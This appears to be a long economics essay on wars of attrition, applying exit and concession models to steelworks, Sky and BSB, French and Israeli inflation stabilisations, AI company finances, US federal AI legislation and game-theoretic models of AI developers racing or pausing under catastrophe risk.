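In 1985 the economists Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff showed that when demand is falling, the larger firm may have to leave first. Suppose a large steelworks has three furnaces and a small one has one, and each works must run at full size or close for good. Each furnace earns £4 million a year, less £1 million for every furnace running in the market, and these earnings fall by a further £1 million every year. With all four furnaces running today, both firms break even. If it had the market to itself, the large works could stay profitable for one more year and the small works for three.

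Both firms know that the large works will close within a year whatever happens. The small works waits, because it would lose £0.5 million during that year and then earn £2 million alone. The large works would lose £1.5 million over the same year and gain nothing, so it closes today. Its size is a handicap because it needs a bigger market to survive, although a large firm with much lower costs might still outlast a small one. Ghemawat and Nalebuff later studied firms that can close part of their capacity, and found that the larger one shrinks until the two are the same size.

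Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) studied firms that know their own costs but not each other's. They assumed that some firms have costs low enough to make money even if the rival never leaves, and so have good reason never to quit. The possibility of facing such a firm leaves a single equilibrium. In it, how long each firm stays depends on its costs and not on a random choice, so the less efficient firm leaves first.

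Private information also changes how long a contest is likely to last. The chance of quitting stays the same from day to day when both sides know each other's costs and gains. When they don't, weaker firms leave early, so the remaining firms are increasingly strong and the quitting rate falls. If staying costs 1 a day and the firms about to quit value the market at 50, the quitting rate is 2% a day. Once the firms about to quit value it at 200, the rate is 0.5%. A contest that has already lasted a long time is then likely to last much longer.

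### Seven months on air

A consortium that included Granada Television, Pearson and Virgin backed BSB, whose government licence required it to build and launch its own satellites. Sky, owned by Rupert Murdoch's News International, rented space on a foreign satellite instead and began broadcasting four channels on 5 February 1989. Technical delays kept BSB off the air until March 1990.

By then Sky was losing about $5 million a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight 'Star Wars'*, and News International had gone from a $70 million profit to a $108 million loss. Murdoch called Sky his biggest gamble, and said he was prepared to bear losses for five years and was "determined to see it through". In the model, such statements help a firm if they make its rival think it might never quit, but a firm that planned to quit next month would want to say the same thing.

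By late 1990 Sky had sold a million dishes, most of them at a discount, and had cut its losses to £2 million a week. BSB had sold fewer than 100,000 and was losing four times as much, according to Tekkiepix, a technology history site. If having the market to itself was worth £800 million to either company, staying was worthwhile for BSB only if Sky had at least a 1% chance of quitting each week, while Sky needed only a 0.25% chance that BSB would quit. With the 1% doubt used above, a company in BSB's position should be 97% likely to quit at the start.

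BSB's seven months in the contest need not contradict that prediction, because nobody knew in March how badly its dishes would sell. The two companies' weekly losses became clear only during the contest, and BSB's owners gave up its independence within months of learning them. It was also less obvious then that Sky was stronger. Murdoch's News Corporation, which owned Sky, spent the autumn trying to refinance more than $7 billion of debt, and a lender's refusal could have forced Sky to quit before BSB did.

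*Simonds-Gooding's Brief Orbit* (Kruger 1991) reports that BSB lost more than £1 billion in total. Perhaps a quarter of that came from attrition, since even losses of £8 million in every week on air would have added up to about £250 million. BSB spent most of the rest on getting started, including $304 million on its satellites. Like the fees the student teams had already paid, that startup money should not have affected BSB's decision to stay.

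### A merger as partial surrender

On 29 October 1990 Murdoch told the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that Sky and BSB would need to merge because both were losing money. They merged four days later. Science Museum Group's *Sky Television* describes the deal as a 50:50 financial merger, but the merged company, BSkyB, kept Sky's satellite system and abandoned BSB's. According to the broadcasting history site Terramedia, officials at the Independent Broadcasting Authority, which regulated BSB, were furious that BSB's managers had let Sky take over a public franchise. BSB conceded in operating terms, but its shareholders did far better than they would have by closing the company, because they kept half of the merged one.

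The model can include a merger if the firm that concedes also gets a share of the prize. Suppose the first firm to ask for a merger gets 40 of the 100 and its rival gets 60. The firms are then fighting only over the difference of 20, so each firm's quitting rate rises from 1% to 5% a day. On average, the contest lasts ten days instead of 50, and the firms' joint loss falls from 100 to 20. If they expect an equal split, they have no reason to fight. By this reasoning, Sky and BSB were fighting partly over the terms of their merger, and the length of the fight suggests that each had hoped for much more than half.

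However, easy mergers can encourage a second firm to enter. A second firm that expects a fight to the end would, like the scooter companies, only lose its launch costs by entering. If both firms expect a merger on the terms above, each can count on 40, so a second firm will enter whenever its launch costs are below 40. The money saved by a shorter fight may then be spent on a second set of satellites.

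Regulators often forbid two rivals to merge into a monopoly, which leaves the whole market to whichever firm survives and lengthens the fight. The Independent Broadcasting Authority was days away from being replaced when Sky and BSB merged, and according to Terramedia this let the merger through. Viewers lost a choice of supplier, but they no longer had to worry about buying a dish from the company that would fail. Before the merger, buying a dish meant betting on which company would survive, much as buying a new kind of camera meant betting on who else would buy one. That risk made people wait, which shrank the market the two firms were fighting for. An industry observer quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991) expected much faster take-up now that viewers faced a single option.

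### Cinemas and laboratory firms

One case cannot show how much rivalry usually delays exit. The economist Yuya Takahashi extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and used it to measure the delay among American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking away their audiences. In a working-paper version of the study, strategic interaction delayed closures by 2.7 years on average. Cinemas' uncertainty about each other's staying power explained less than 4% of that delay.

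Business stealing explained the rest, as it explained most of the effect of competition on hospitals' scanner purchases. It makes a cinema close later than a single owner of all the town's cinemas would choose, even if the rival owners know each other's costs. The delay also benefited people who liked having a cinema nearby, so the owners' losses overstate the loss to society. The estimate depends on the model, because Takahashi could observe when cinemas closed but not when they would have closed without rivals.

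Ryan Oprea, Bart Wilson and Arthur Zillante ran an exit experiment in a laboratory, where they could control what each firm knew. Their subjects managed firms in an overcrowded market and decided how long to bear the losses. The less efficient firm usually left first, and exit times were surprisingly close to the model's predictions. The results support the version of the theory in which each firm knows only its own costs, but the experiment was designed to match that version. Unlike BSB's backers, the subjects knew what winning was worth and could not merge.

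### Whether AI developers are waiting for each other to quit

Loss-making AI developers resemble Sky and BSB in that they sell similar products, have cut prices to win each other's customers, and need investors to cover the losses. Quitting would mean leaving the market, not agreeing to stop AI development. Whether they are in a war of attrition depends on what they gain from their losses. Sky's losses in 1990 were worth bearing largely because BSB might quit. A company that spends money on a better product or a larger customer base can profit even if its rivals stay.

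Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge that arose because Anthropic's value had risen. Its operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion.

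OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the third quarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. Adjusted margins leave out pay in shares and some other costs. Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

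| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI's figures give some support to the idea of a war of attrition. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, helped by price cuts, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each new dollar of revenue. It ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Investors who keep funding losses of this size without growth need another reason to expect a profit, such as a rival's departure.

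Funding also matters in such a contest, and the gap between the two companies has widened. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion in November by selling shares to the public and to a group of its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, which would cover less than five months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, although operating losses are not the same as cash spent. In Myatt's model, a company that looks this much weaker should leave at once, but OpenAI shows no sign of leaving. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that its advertising business was growing fast and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

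Anthropic's accounts suggest otherwise. On its adjusted figures it makes a profit while OpenAI, Google and several others are still competing with it, so it doesn't need any of them to quit. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of quarterly revenue, and hardly a price war on the scale of Sky's discounted dishes.

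Company values are a further test of whether firms are in a war of attrition, which Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson define as a game in which the payoff from quitting falls over time. BSB's owners would have done better to quit in April than in October. But investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and $1.5 trillion in November. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and even after it lowered its target for a new funding round, it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An owner of either company who sold out in the spring would have received less than one who waited. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because no one has paid the target price and a failed funding round could reverse the conclusion.

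The number of competitors is also hard to reconcile with a fight for a single prize. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that when only one firm can win, and a firm that leaves stops paying, all but two firms drop out immediately. Agastya and McAfee note that this holds even when costs are private. Yet at least half a dozen well-funded companies have gone on developing leading AI models for years, and some even help fund their rivals. Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI models, were among the suppliers that bought Anthropic's shares in November. News International, by contrast, did not put money into BSB until their fight was over.

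Outlasting a rival would probably also be worth less to an AI company than it was to Sky. BSkyB ran the only satellite service in Britain and could set its prices freely. If OpenAI closed, its customers could move to any of several companies, or to open-weight models. The survivors would gain customers but could not raise prices much.

On this evidence, Anthropic's losses are a large but ordinary investment. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. OpenAI's losses could be either an ordinary investment or the cost of waiting for a rival to quit. Its operating loss fell from $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 to $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026, as expected of an investment that is slowly paying off, but revenue has been flat since September,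 which could reverse the improvement.

If demand slowed for a long time, both companies would have more computing capacity than the market could pay for, like the two steelworks, and each would have a reason to hope that the other closed first. The large steelworks closed first because it needed the bigger market. Anthropic might not be the safer of the two companies, despite its better figures today, because a company can't shed the costs of long-term commitments by shrinking.

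## Inflation stabilisations delayed by a dispute over who pays

A company can end a war of attrition by leaving the market. Political groups in the same country can't leave, but they can still try to outlast each other when they disagree about who should pay most of a shared bill.

A government that spends more than it collects in taxes, and cannot borrow the whole difference, may print money to cover the gap. Prices then rise quickly and savings lose their value. A stabilisation ends the inflation by raising taxes or cutting spending until the government no longer needs to print money. Countries have often put this off for years after nearly everyone agreed it was necessary, while growing government debt made it more expensive.

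Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, attribute the delay to a dispute over how to divide the cost of stabilising. A single ruler who would eventually have to pay the whole cost would pay it at once. They reject the idea that governments wait until things get bad enough, because ministers can see the trouble coming, so this would mean that countries that stabilise late are less rational than those that stabilise early.

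### Two groups and one bill

Suppose ending an inflation requires 100 in new taxes, and employers and workers can each block any plan. Whichever group gives way will pay 70, and the other will pay 30. Until one gives way, inflation costs each group something every month. Each group knows its own monthly cost, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4.

A group that holds out for another month bears that month's cost, but the other group may give way in the meantime, which would save it 40. It therefore holds out as long as

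chance that the other gives way this month × 40 > own monthly cost.

Sky and BSB faced the same trade-off. In a delayed stabilisation, as in other contests where each side knows only its own costs, the chance that the other side gives way falls over time. If both groups follow the same rule, a group that loses c a month gives way after 40 × (1/c − 1/4) months. That is about 3 months for a group that loses 3 a month, 10 for one that loses 2, and 30 for one that loses 1.

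A short calculation confirms the ten-month figure. After ten months, any group that loses more than 2 a month has already given way. Over the next month, groups that lose between 1.9 and 2 give way, which is one in twenty of those that could still be holding out. For a group that loses 2 a month, a one-in-twenty chance of saving 40 is worth 2, the same as its loss from waiting another month.

On average, one group gives way after ten months. By then the delay has cost the two groups a combined 20, half the amount in dispute.

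### Why nobody accepts the same terms sooner

Suppose the workers lose 2 a month and the employers lose 1. The workers give way after ten months, so they have lost 20 and then pay 70, while the employers have lost 10 and pay 30. Both would have been better off if the workers had accepted the same terms on the first day.

But on the first day the workers don't know that they are the weaker side. To them, there is an even chance that the employers lose more than 2 a month and will give way first. Being ready to hold out for ten months costs them about 64 on average, compared with 70 if they give way at once. Each side's refusal to give way is reasonable, although both end up worse off when neither does.

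As with the merger terms for Sky and BSB, a more unequal split leaves more to fight over and lengthens the delay.

| Share paid by the group that gives way | Amount at stake | Average delay (months) | Joint cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 70% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 80 | 20 | 40 |

In Alesina and Drazen's model the government's debt, and with it the tax bill, grows during the delay. A group gives way when the other's concession rate falls to

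rγ(θ + ½ − α) ÷ (2α − 1).

Here r is the interest rate, γ is the share of government spending covered by inflation instead of borrowing, and α is the share of the new taxes paid by the group that gives way. θ is the harm that inflation does to a group for each unit of revenue it raises, on top of the revenue itself. If r is 10%, γ is one half and θ is 1, a group gives way once the other group's rate of giving way falls to 22.5% a year when α is 60%, but holds out until that rate falls to 5.8% when α is 80%. If θ is less than α − ½, the group never gives way, because living with the inflation hurts it less than paying the larger share of the new taxes would.

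Anything that makes delay less painful makes it last longer. Many countries with high inflation index wages, so that wages rise automatically with prices. If indexation halved both groups' monthly costs in the example, the average delay would double to twenty months and the joint cost would still be 20. A crisis that doubled their monthly costs would halve the delay, again leaving the joint cost unchanged. Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli showed that a crisis can leave people better off by ending the dispute sooner.

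The model takes the split as given, so it doesn't explain why the groups cannot settle on something close to half each.

### France, 1924 to 1926

After the First World War the French government had large debts, and by the early 1920s it was clear that German reparations would not cover them. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, which fall mostly on the poor. Socialists wanted a levy on wealth and steeper income tax for the rich. In autumn 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed a compromise, raising everyone's income tax by 20%. Both groups opposed it, and parliament did nothing about the deficit for eighteen months.

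In March 1924 the prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, finally got a conservative tax bill through parliament. That spring an alliance of left-wing parties won the election, and its members then argued among themselves over the wealth levy. Wholesale prices rose by about half in the year to July 1926. The franc, which had stood at 25 to the pound before the war, fell past 240.

Poincaré returned to office on 23 July 1926 with extraordinary powers. His cabinet included Édouard Herriot, a leader of the left-wing alliance, whose own government had fallen two days earlier. By the end of the year the franc had recovered to a little over 120 to the pound.

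According to Alesina and Drazen, Poincaré's 1926 programme was much like his 1924 one. It raised taxes on goods and on the incomes of the lower middle class, and cut tax rates sharply for the richest. It imposed no wealth levy apart from a mild one-off tax on property. Bondholders also paid. In 1928 France fixed the franc at a fifth of its pre-war gold value, so anyone who had kept savings in government bonds since before the war had lost most of that money.

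The similarity of the two programmes is good evidence for the model, since it suggests that the left gave way because of the cost of waiting, not because the terms had improved. But the similarity doesn't rule out another explanation, associated with the economist Thomas Sargent, that a stabilisation works when the public believes the government will stick to it. Poincaré had a much broader majority in 1926 than in 1924, so investors had more reason to believe him.

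Two comparisons in Alesina and Drazen support their account. Britain also had a large deficit after the First World War, but the Conservatives were strong enough to impose their preferred solution quickly. In the 1930s France deadlocked over its deficit again, this time with falling prices, and the dispute was still unresolved when the Second World War began. Without inflation, delay may have hurt each side too little for either to give way.

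### Israel, 1984 to 1985

Israeli prices rose by about 445% in 1984. That September the two main parties, Labour and Likud, formed a government of national unity. It first tried temporary agreements with unions and employers to hold down wages and prices, but inflation soon returned. In July 1985 the government combined a wage and price freeze with a devaluation and a large cut in the budget deficit. Inflation fell to about 20% in 1986.

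In an earlier version of *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) attribute the deadlock to workers' unwillingness to accept big falls in employment and real (inflation-adjusted) wages. The government had previously rejected many parts of the July plan when others proposed them. According to Alesina and Drazen, the plan differed from earlier failed attempts by putting a heavier burden on workers. Real wages fell at first but recovered during 1986.

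Israel fits the model less well than France. Neither party had defeated the other, and the unity government had been in office for ten months before it acted. The United States also promised $1.5 billion in emergency aid. Aid can end a dispute if donors insist on a plan, or prolong it by making delay less painful. Widespread indexation had made inflation easier to live with, which may help explain why Israelis put up with it for so long.

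### Evidence from many countries

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi tested the model in *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), using a large sample of rich and poor countries from 1960 to 2003. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit was above 4.75% of national income or its inflation was above about 14%, either of which put it in the worst quarter of the sample.

In the year after a deficit crisis, the deficit fell by an average of 1.5% of national income in countries without a directly elected president, and by 3.4% in countries with one. Inflation fell by 3.7 percentage points in the first group and 11.6 in the second. Deficits also fell further when the head of government faced fewer legal and political constraints. A government whose party controlled parliament cut the deficit faster in the first year after a crisis, but this extra response had disappeared by the third. Agreements with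 the International Monetary Fund had a weak effect at best.

These results are consistent with a war of attrition, in which a group gives way sooner if it has little power to block the government. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a government facing fewer obstacles does everything faster. The overall fall after a crisis is even weaker evidence, because countries chosen for an unusually bad year would tend to look better the next year even if they did nothing.

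Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, used a test that partly avoids this problem. They found that countries with extremely high inflation later performed better than countries whose inflation had been moderately high. A drift back towards the average would narrow the gap between the two groups but would not reverse their order. They found the same pattern for very large gaps between official and black-market exchange rates, but not for budget deficits, foreign deficits or shrinking economies. Alesina and colleagues, however, found unusually sharp cuts in budget deficits above 10.6% of national income.

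Deficits also fell slightly more when a government had longer left in office, by up to 0.2% of national income for each extra year. Time left in office had no clear effect on inflation. In the war-of-attrition account, groups hold out before an election in case they win it, and the election result shows which group is stronger. But as the study acknowledges, governments that feared voters would also make their cuts early in a term.

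Javier Hamann and Alessandro Prati studied inflations above 40% a year and found that a stabilisation did not become more likely as time passed. Alesina and his co-authors expected the opposite, and suggest that indexation could explain the result by making inflation easier to bear. The result may be consistent with their model even without indexation. In the model, a country is more likely to have stabilised after five years than after two, but the chance of stabilising in any given month falls over time, as in the example of the employers and workers.

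### Not knowing who would gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains delay without any contest between groups. Suppose a reform would make 60 voters out of 100 richer by £200 each and the other 40 poorer by £200 each. Forty of the winners already work in industries that will grow, so they know they will gain. The other 60 voters work in industries that will shrink. Twenty of them will find better jobs, but nobody knows which twenty.

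Each of these 60 voters has a one-in-three chance of gaining £200 and a two-in-three chance of losing £200, for an expected loss of £67. All 60 vote against the reform, although it would make a majority better off and raise total income by £4,000.

The sure winners could offer the others £67 each to change their votes. That would cost £4,000 in all, half of the sure winners' gain. But once the reform had passed, 60 voters would be better off and could vote to stop the payments, so the others would have little reason to trust the offer.

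Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that harms most of them. They could repeal it once they found out who had lost, but they learn nothing about who would lose from a reform they reject, so over time uncertainty favours the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each, an authoritarian government opened the country to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's strongest defender.

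In a war of attrition, groups know roughly what each plan would cost them, and delay alone can lead one to accept a plan it had refused. In Fernandez and Rodrik's account, most people oppose the reform until someone imposes it, and waiting does not change their minds. France in the 1920s looks more like a war of attrition, because it was obvious whom a wealth levy or a tax on goods would hit. In Israel, workers could not know which of them would lose their jobs, so both explanations may apply.

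### Federal AI legislation in the United States

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI systems, although *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers were increasingly willing to regulate. This delay resembles the inflation cases if the two sides agree that they need a law and each is waiting for the other to concede on its terms.

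The clearest dispute has been over state laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have required regular audits of leading developers and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

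In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed for uniform national standards. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

If developers conceded and the states kept their powers, developers would face rules that vary by state, some of which could be stricter than the federal ones. If safety groups conceded and federal law overrode the states, they would lose laws such as California's, which already requires developers to publish their safety plans, and might get weaker rules in return.

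Delay hurts the two sides in different ways. Developers have to follow several state laws, as well as a federal system of early access and export controls that the government can change without a vote. Safety groups go without a federal regulator with clear legal power to block a dangerous model, but the state laws stay in force. Delay may also bring safety groups better terms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, that would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

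Supporters of a national rulebook seem to have lost ground on that one point, as the weaker side does in a war of attrition. But a bill's sponsors can drop a demand without their opponents accepting the rest of the bill. The proposals also differ in how much they would regulate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

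The dispute as a whole looks more like a disagreement about what the law should do. In Alesina and Drazen's model, each side would eventually rather accept the other's plan than have no plan, but many safety advocates appear to prefer no federal law to a weak one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated in October could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and could forestall stronger laws later. People who believe this have no reason to concede, however long the delay lasts, just as a group with a low enough θ never concedes.

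Six months is also a short time for Congress to spend on a new and complicated law, and election timing explains part of the delay. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged Congress unlikely to act on the main dangers before the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. A serious AI accident could turn the disagreement into a war of attrition if it made both sides prefer even the other's bill to further delay.

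## Two AI developers that would both rather stop: what the models predict

Without a federal law, AI developers that want to slow down have to rely on each other to do the same. Several of their executives have said they would stop if their rivals did. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg (who co-wrote the model behind the hospital example) and Andrew Koh study when companies that care only about profit would slow down or stop. In one paper a company that stops can never restart, while in the other companies can slow down and speed up whenever they like.

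### When each company can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that develop a technology at the same speed until they stop. A company that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival moves further ahead. A disaster could end both companies' profits for good, but only while at least one of them is still developing. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) depends only on the more advanced technology.

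A company deciding whether to continue compares the hazard with the rate at which further development raises its profits. Suppose development raises profits at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time by improving the product, and at a further 0.5 by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches their total of 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. From then on, a company that knew its rival had stopped would stop too.

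This limits the race if each company sees at once when the other stops. At 3.5, a company that stops can count on its rival to follow, and both are better off stopping together than going on. Because stopping also stops the rival, the full danger counts in each company's decision, unlike in Tan's model of two rivals, where the danger cancels out because the other side will deploy anyway.

If AI companies can instantly see whether a rival has stopped, each has more reason to stop, because its rival then has less reason to continue. Among the hospitals, instant observation instead rewarded buying early, since a hospital postponed its own purchase when it saw its neighbour buy a scanner.

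A race with a limit can still be very dangerous. If both companies continue to 3.5, the chance of a disaster by then is 78%. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower bound, the point at which a company would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. In this example the lower bound is 1.9, and the chance of a disaster by then is already 44%. The companies accept these odds because they count only their own lost profits.

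### When the rival notices late

Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example to study detection lags. A company's profits rise at a rate of α = 0.5 with its own development and fall at a rate of β = 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard is constant at λ = 1, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. Because λ is greater than α, each company would stop immediately if it knew the other had stopped. The table gives the value of three outcomes to a company that now earns 1 per unit of time.

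| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never notices | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

Racing is worth little because a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. Stopping unnoticed is worth even less, because the danger remains and the company falls behind. These numbers don't meet the paper's condition that r exceeds α − β, but the values are still finite because the hazard is so high.

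Now suppose the rival notices the stop after a random lag. If ω is the detection rate, the average lag is 1/ω, and stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

If the rival takes 15 units of time on average to notice that a company has stopped, stopping first is worth 1.18, the same as racing forever. The two are equal, even though disaster comes before the rival notices in 15 cases out of 16, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the average lag is longer, neither company gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium.

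Both companies stopping at once is also an equilibrium, whatever the lag. Slow detection therefore makes an endless race possible but not inevitable.

With a shorter lag, an endless race is no longer an equilibrium, but each company would still rather stop second, just as Sky and BSB each wanted the other to quit first. If the average lag is 0.1, stopping first is worth 8.9. If the rival stops now, a company that keeps developing until it sees this gets 9.5, or 0.6 more. But each unit of time that both spend racing lowers the value of stopping together by 7.5, so a company that waits more than about 0.08 units would lose more than it could gain.

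In general, if detection is fast enough, the race exceeds its limit under instant observation by at most an amount roughly proportional to the lag. A more dangerous technology also makes stopping easier. If the hazard were 2 instead of 1, the longest lag at which an endless race is ruled out would rise from 15 to 35.

### Doubting that the rival would ever stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. They measure trust by odds, the probability that the rival is willing to stop divided by the probability that it isn't. Odds of 0.09 mean the rival has about a one in twelve chance of being willing to stop.

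A company that stops when its rival never will gets a payoff of 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. It takes that risk only if the odds that the rival is willing to stop, multiplied by what the company gains if the rival is, come to at least 0.44. That gain depends on which of the two ways to stop the company chooses.

- Both companies can stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the gain is the difference between stopping on the date and waiting for proof.
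- One company can stop first and hope that the other will notice and follow. The gain is the difference between doing this and racing forever.

With an average lag of two units, these conditions give three cases, depending on how likely each company thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. Below 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, a company does better by stopping first whenever its rival seems likely to hold out, so an endless race between two companies willing to stop becomes unlikely. At 50%, the probability that two such companies race forever is at most 4%.

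In the satellite television example, the same kind of doubt made the weaker company leave at once, because leaving ended its losses. An AI developer that stops is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival, so doubt leads it to keep racing.

These trust levels are low because racing almost certainly ends in ruin in the example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a company would have more to lose by stopping alone. With the same lag of two units, every equilibrium would be an endless race unless each company thought there was at least a 38% chance that the other was willing to stop.

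### How faster detection can hurt

Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof. With trust odds of 0.09, a company needs a gain of at least 4.84 before it will risk stopping, because 0.09 × 4.84 is about 0.44. The table shows how the two gains change with the lag.

| Average lag | Gain from stopping on the same date | Gain from stopping first | Equilibria |
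|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.0 | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Both race forever |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 6.5 | One can stop first and the other follow |

Stopping on the same date fails once the detection rate exceeds about 0.43, which corresponds to an average detection lag of 2.3 time units. Stopping first is worthwhile only when the rate exceeds about 1.79, an average lag of 0.56 units. Between those rates, the two companies race forever even though both would be willing to stop.

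Even in the last row, two companies that would both rather stop might still race forever, though Fudenberg and Koh's bound limits the probability to at most 56%. If a company thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival would ever stop, stopping first isn't worthwhile even with instant detection.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if trust is low and the companies are relying on a shared stopping date. In this example, better monitoring helps again only once it cuts the lag to about a quarter of the length at which joint stopping fails.

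### Slowing down instead of stopping

A company that has stopped developing AI can often start again, and the systems it has already built may remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include both possibilities in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can each choose any development speed from 0 to 1 at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable company's technology is at or below the level safety research can handle. Above that level, both companies face a hazard until safety research catches up, even if development has paused.

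In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and safety advances at half the maximum speed. A company that slows to that speed gives up profit growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If its rival slows too, the company gets back 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because the rival does less damage to its profits. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile if it avoids a hazard above 0.5, but slowing alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard above 1.

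The hazard may grow during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give an endless race, starting at the safety level, the same value as the changing hazard does. For example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit above the safety level has an effective hazard of 0.9.

Racing is the only equilibrium when the effective hazard is below 0.5, and pacing is the only one when it is above 1. Between those values, both are equilibria, and the companies get the better outcome only if each expects the other to slow down.

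At 0.9, for instance, two level companies each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing. Suppose instead that one company is level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its rival. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader moves at half speed while the laggard races until it catches up 0.2 units of time later, and then both pace. This is worth 0.37 to the leader per unit of its current profits, compared with 0.345 from racing. If the leader expected the laggard to keep racing after catching up, slowing down would be worth only 0.340, so the leader would race.

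Pacing also fails if safety research is too far behind. When two tied companies are above the safety level and face a constant hazard of 0.9, they pause for safety research only if it can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they race, because they would lose too much profit and face too much danger while waiting.

The length of a unit of time in the example depends on the discount rate. If companies discount future profits at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years. A company's own development then raises its profits by about 7% a year, far more slowly than AI companies' revenues have grown.

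Suppose instead that a company's own progress doubles its profits each year and its rival's equal progress cuts them by 45%, with the same 10% discount rate and safety still advancing at half speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 0.047 and 0.35 a year. Pacing becomes an equilibrium only if racing carries at least about a 5% yearly chance of disaster, and a company would slow down alone only if that chance were at least about 29%. The range between the cutoffs has width (1 − g)β, so it widens as each company's progress hurts the other more. Within that range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other.

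### What "only" covers

These results are about strategies that depend on the companies' current capabilities and the state of safety research, not on past behavior. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect. "Only racing" means racing is an equilibrium and no Markov perfect equilibrium keeps two level companies pacing forever. "Only pacing" means pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, of the two strategies Fudenberg and Koh compare. Other equilibria may exist.

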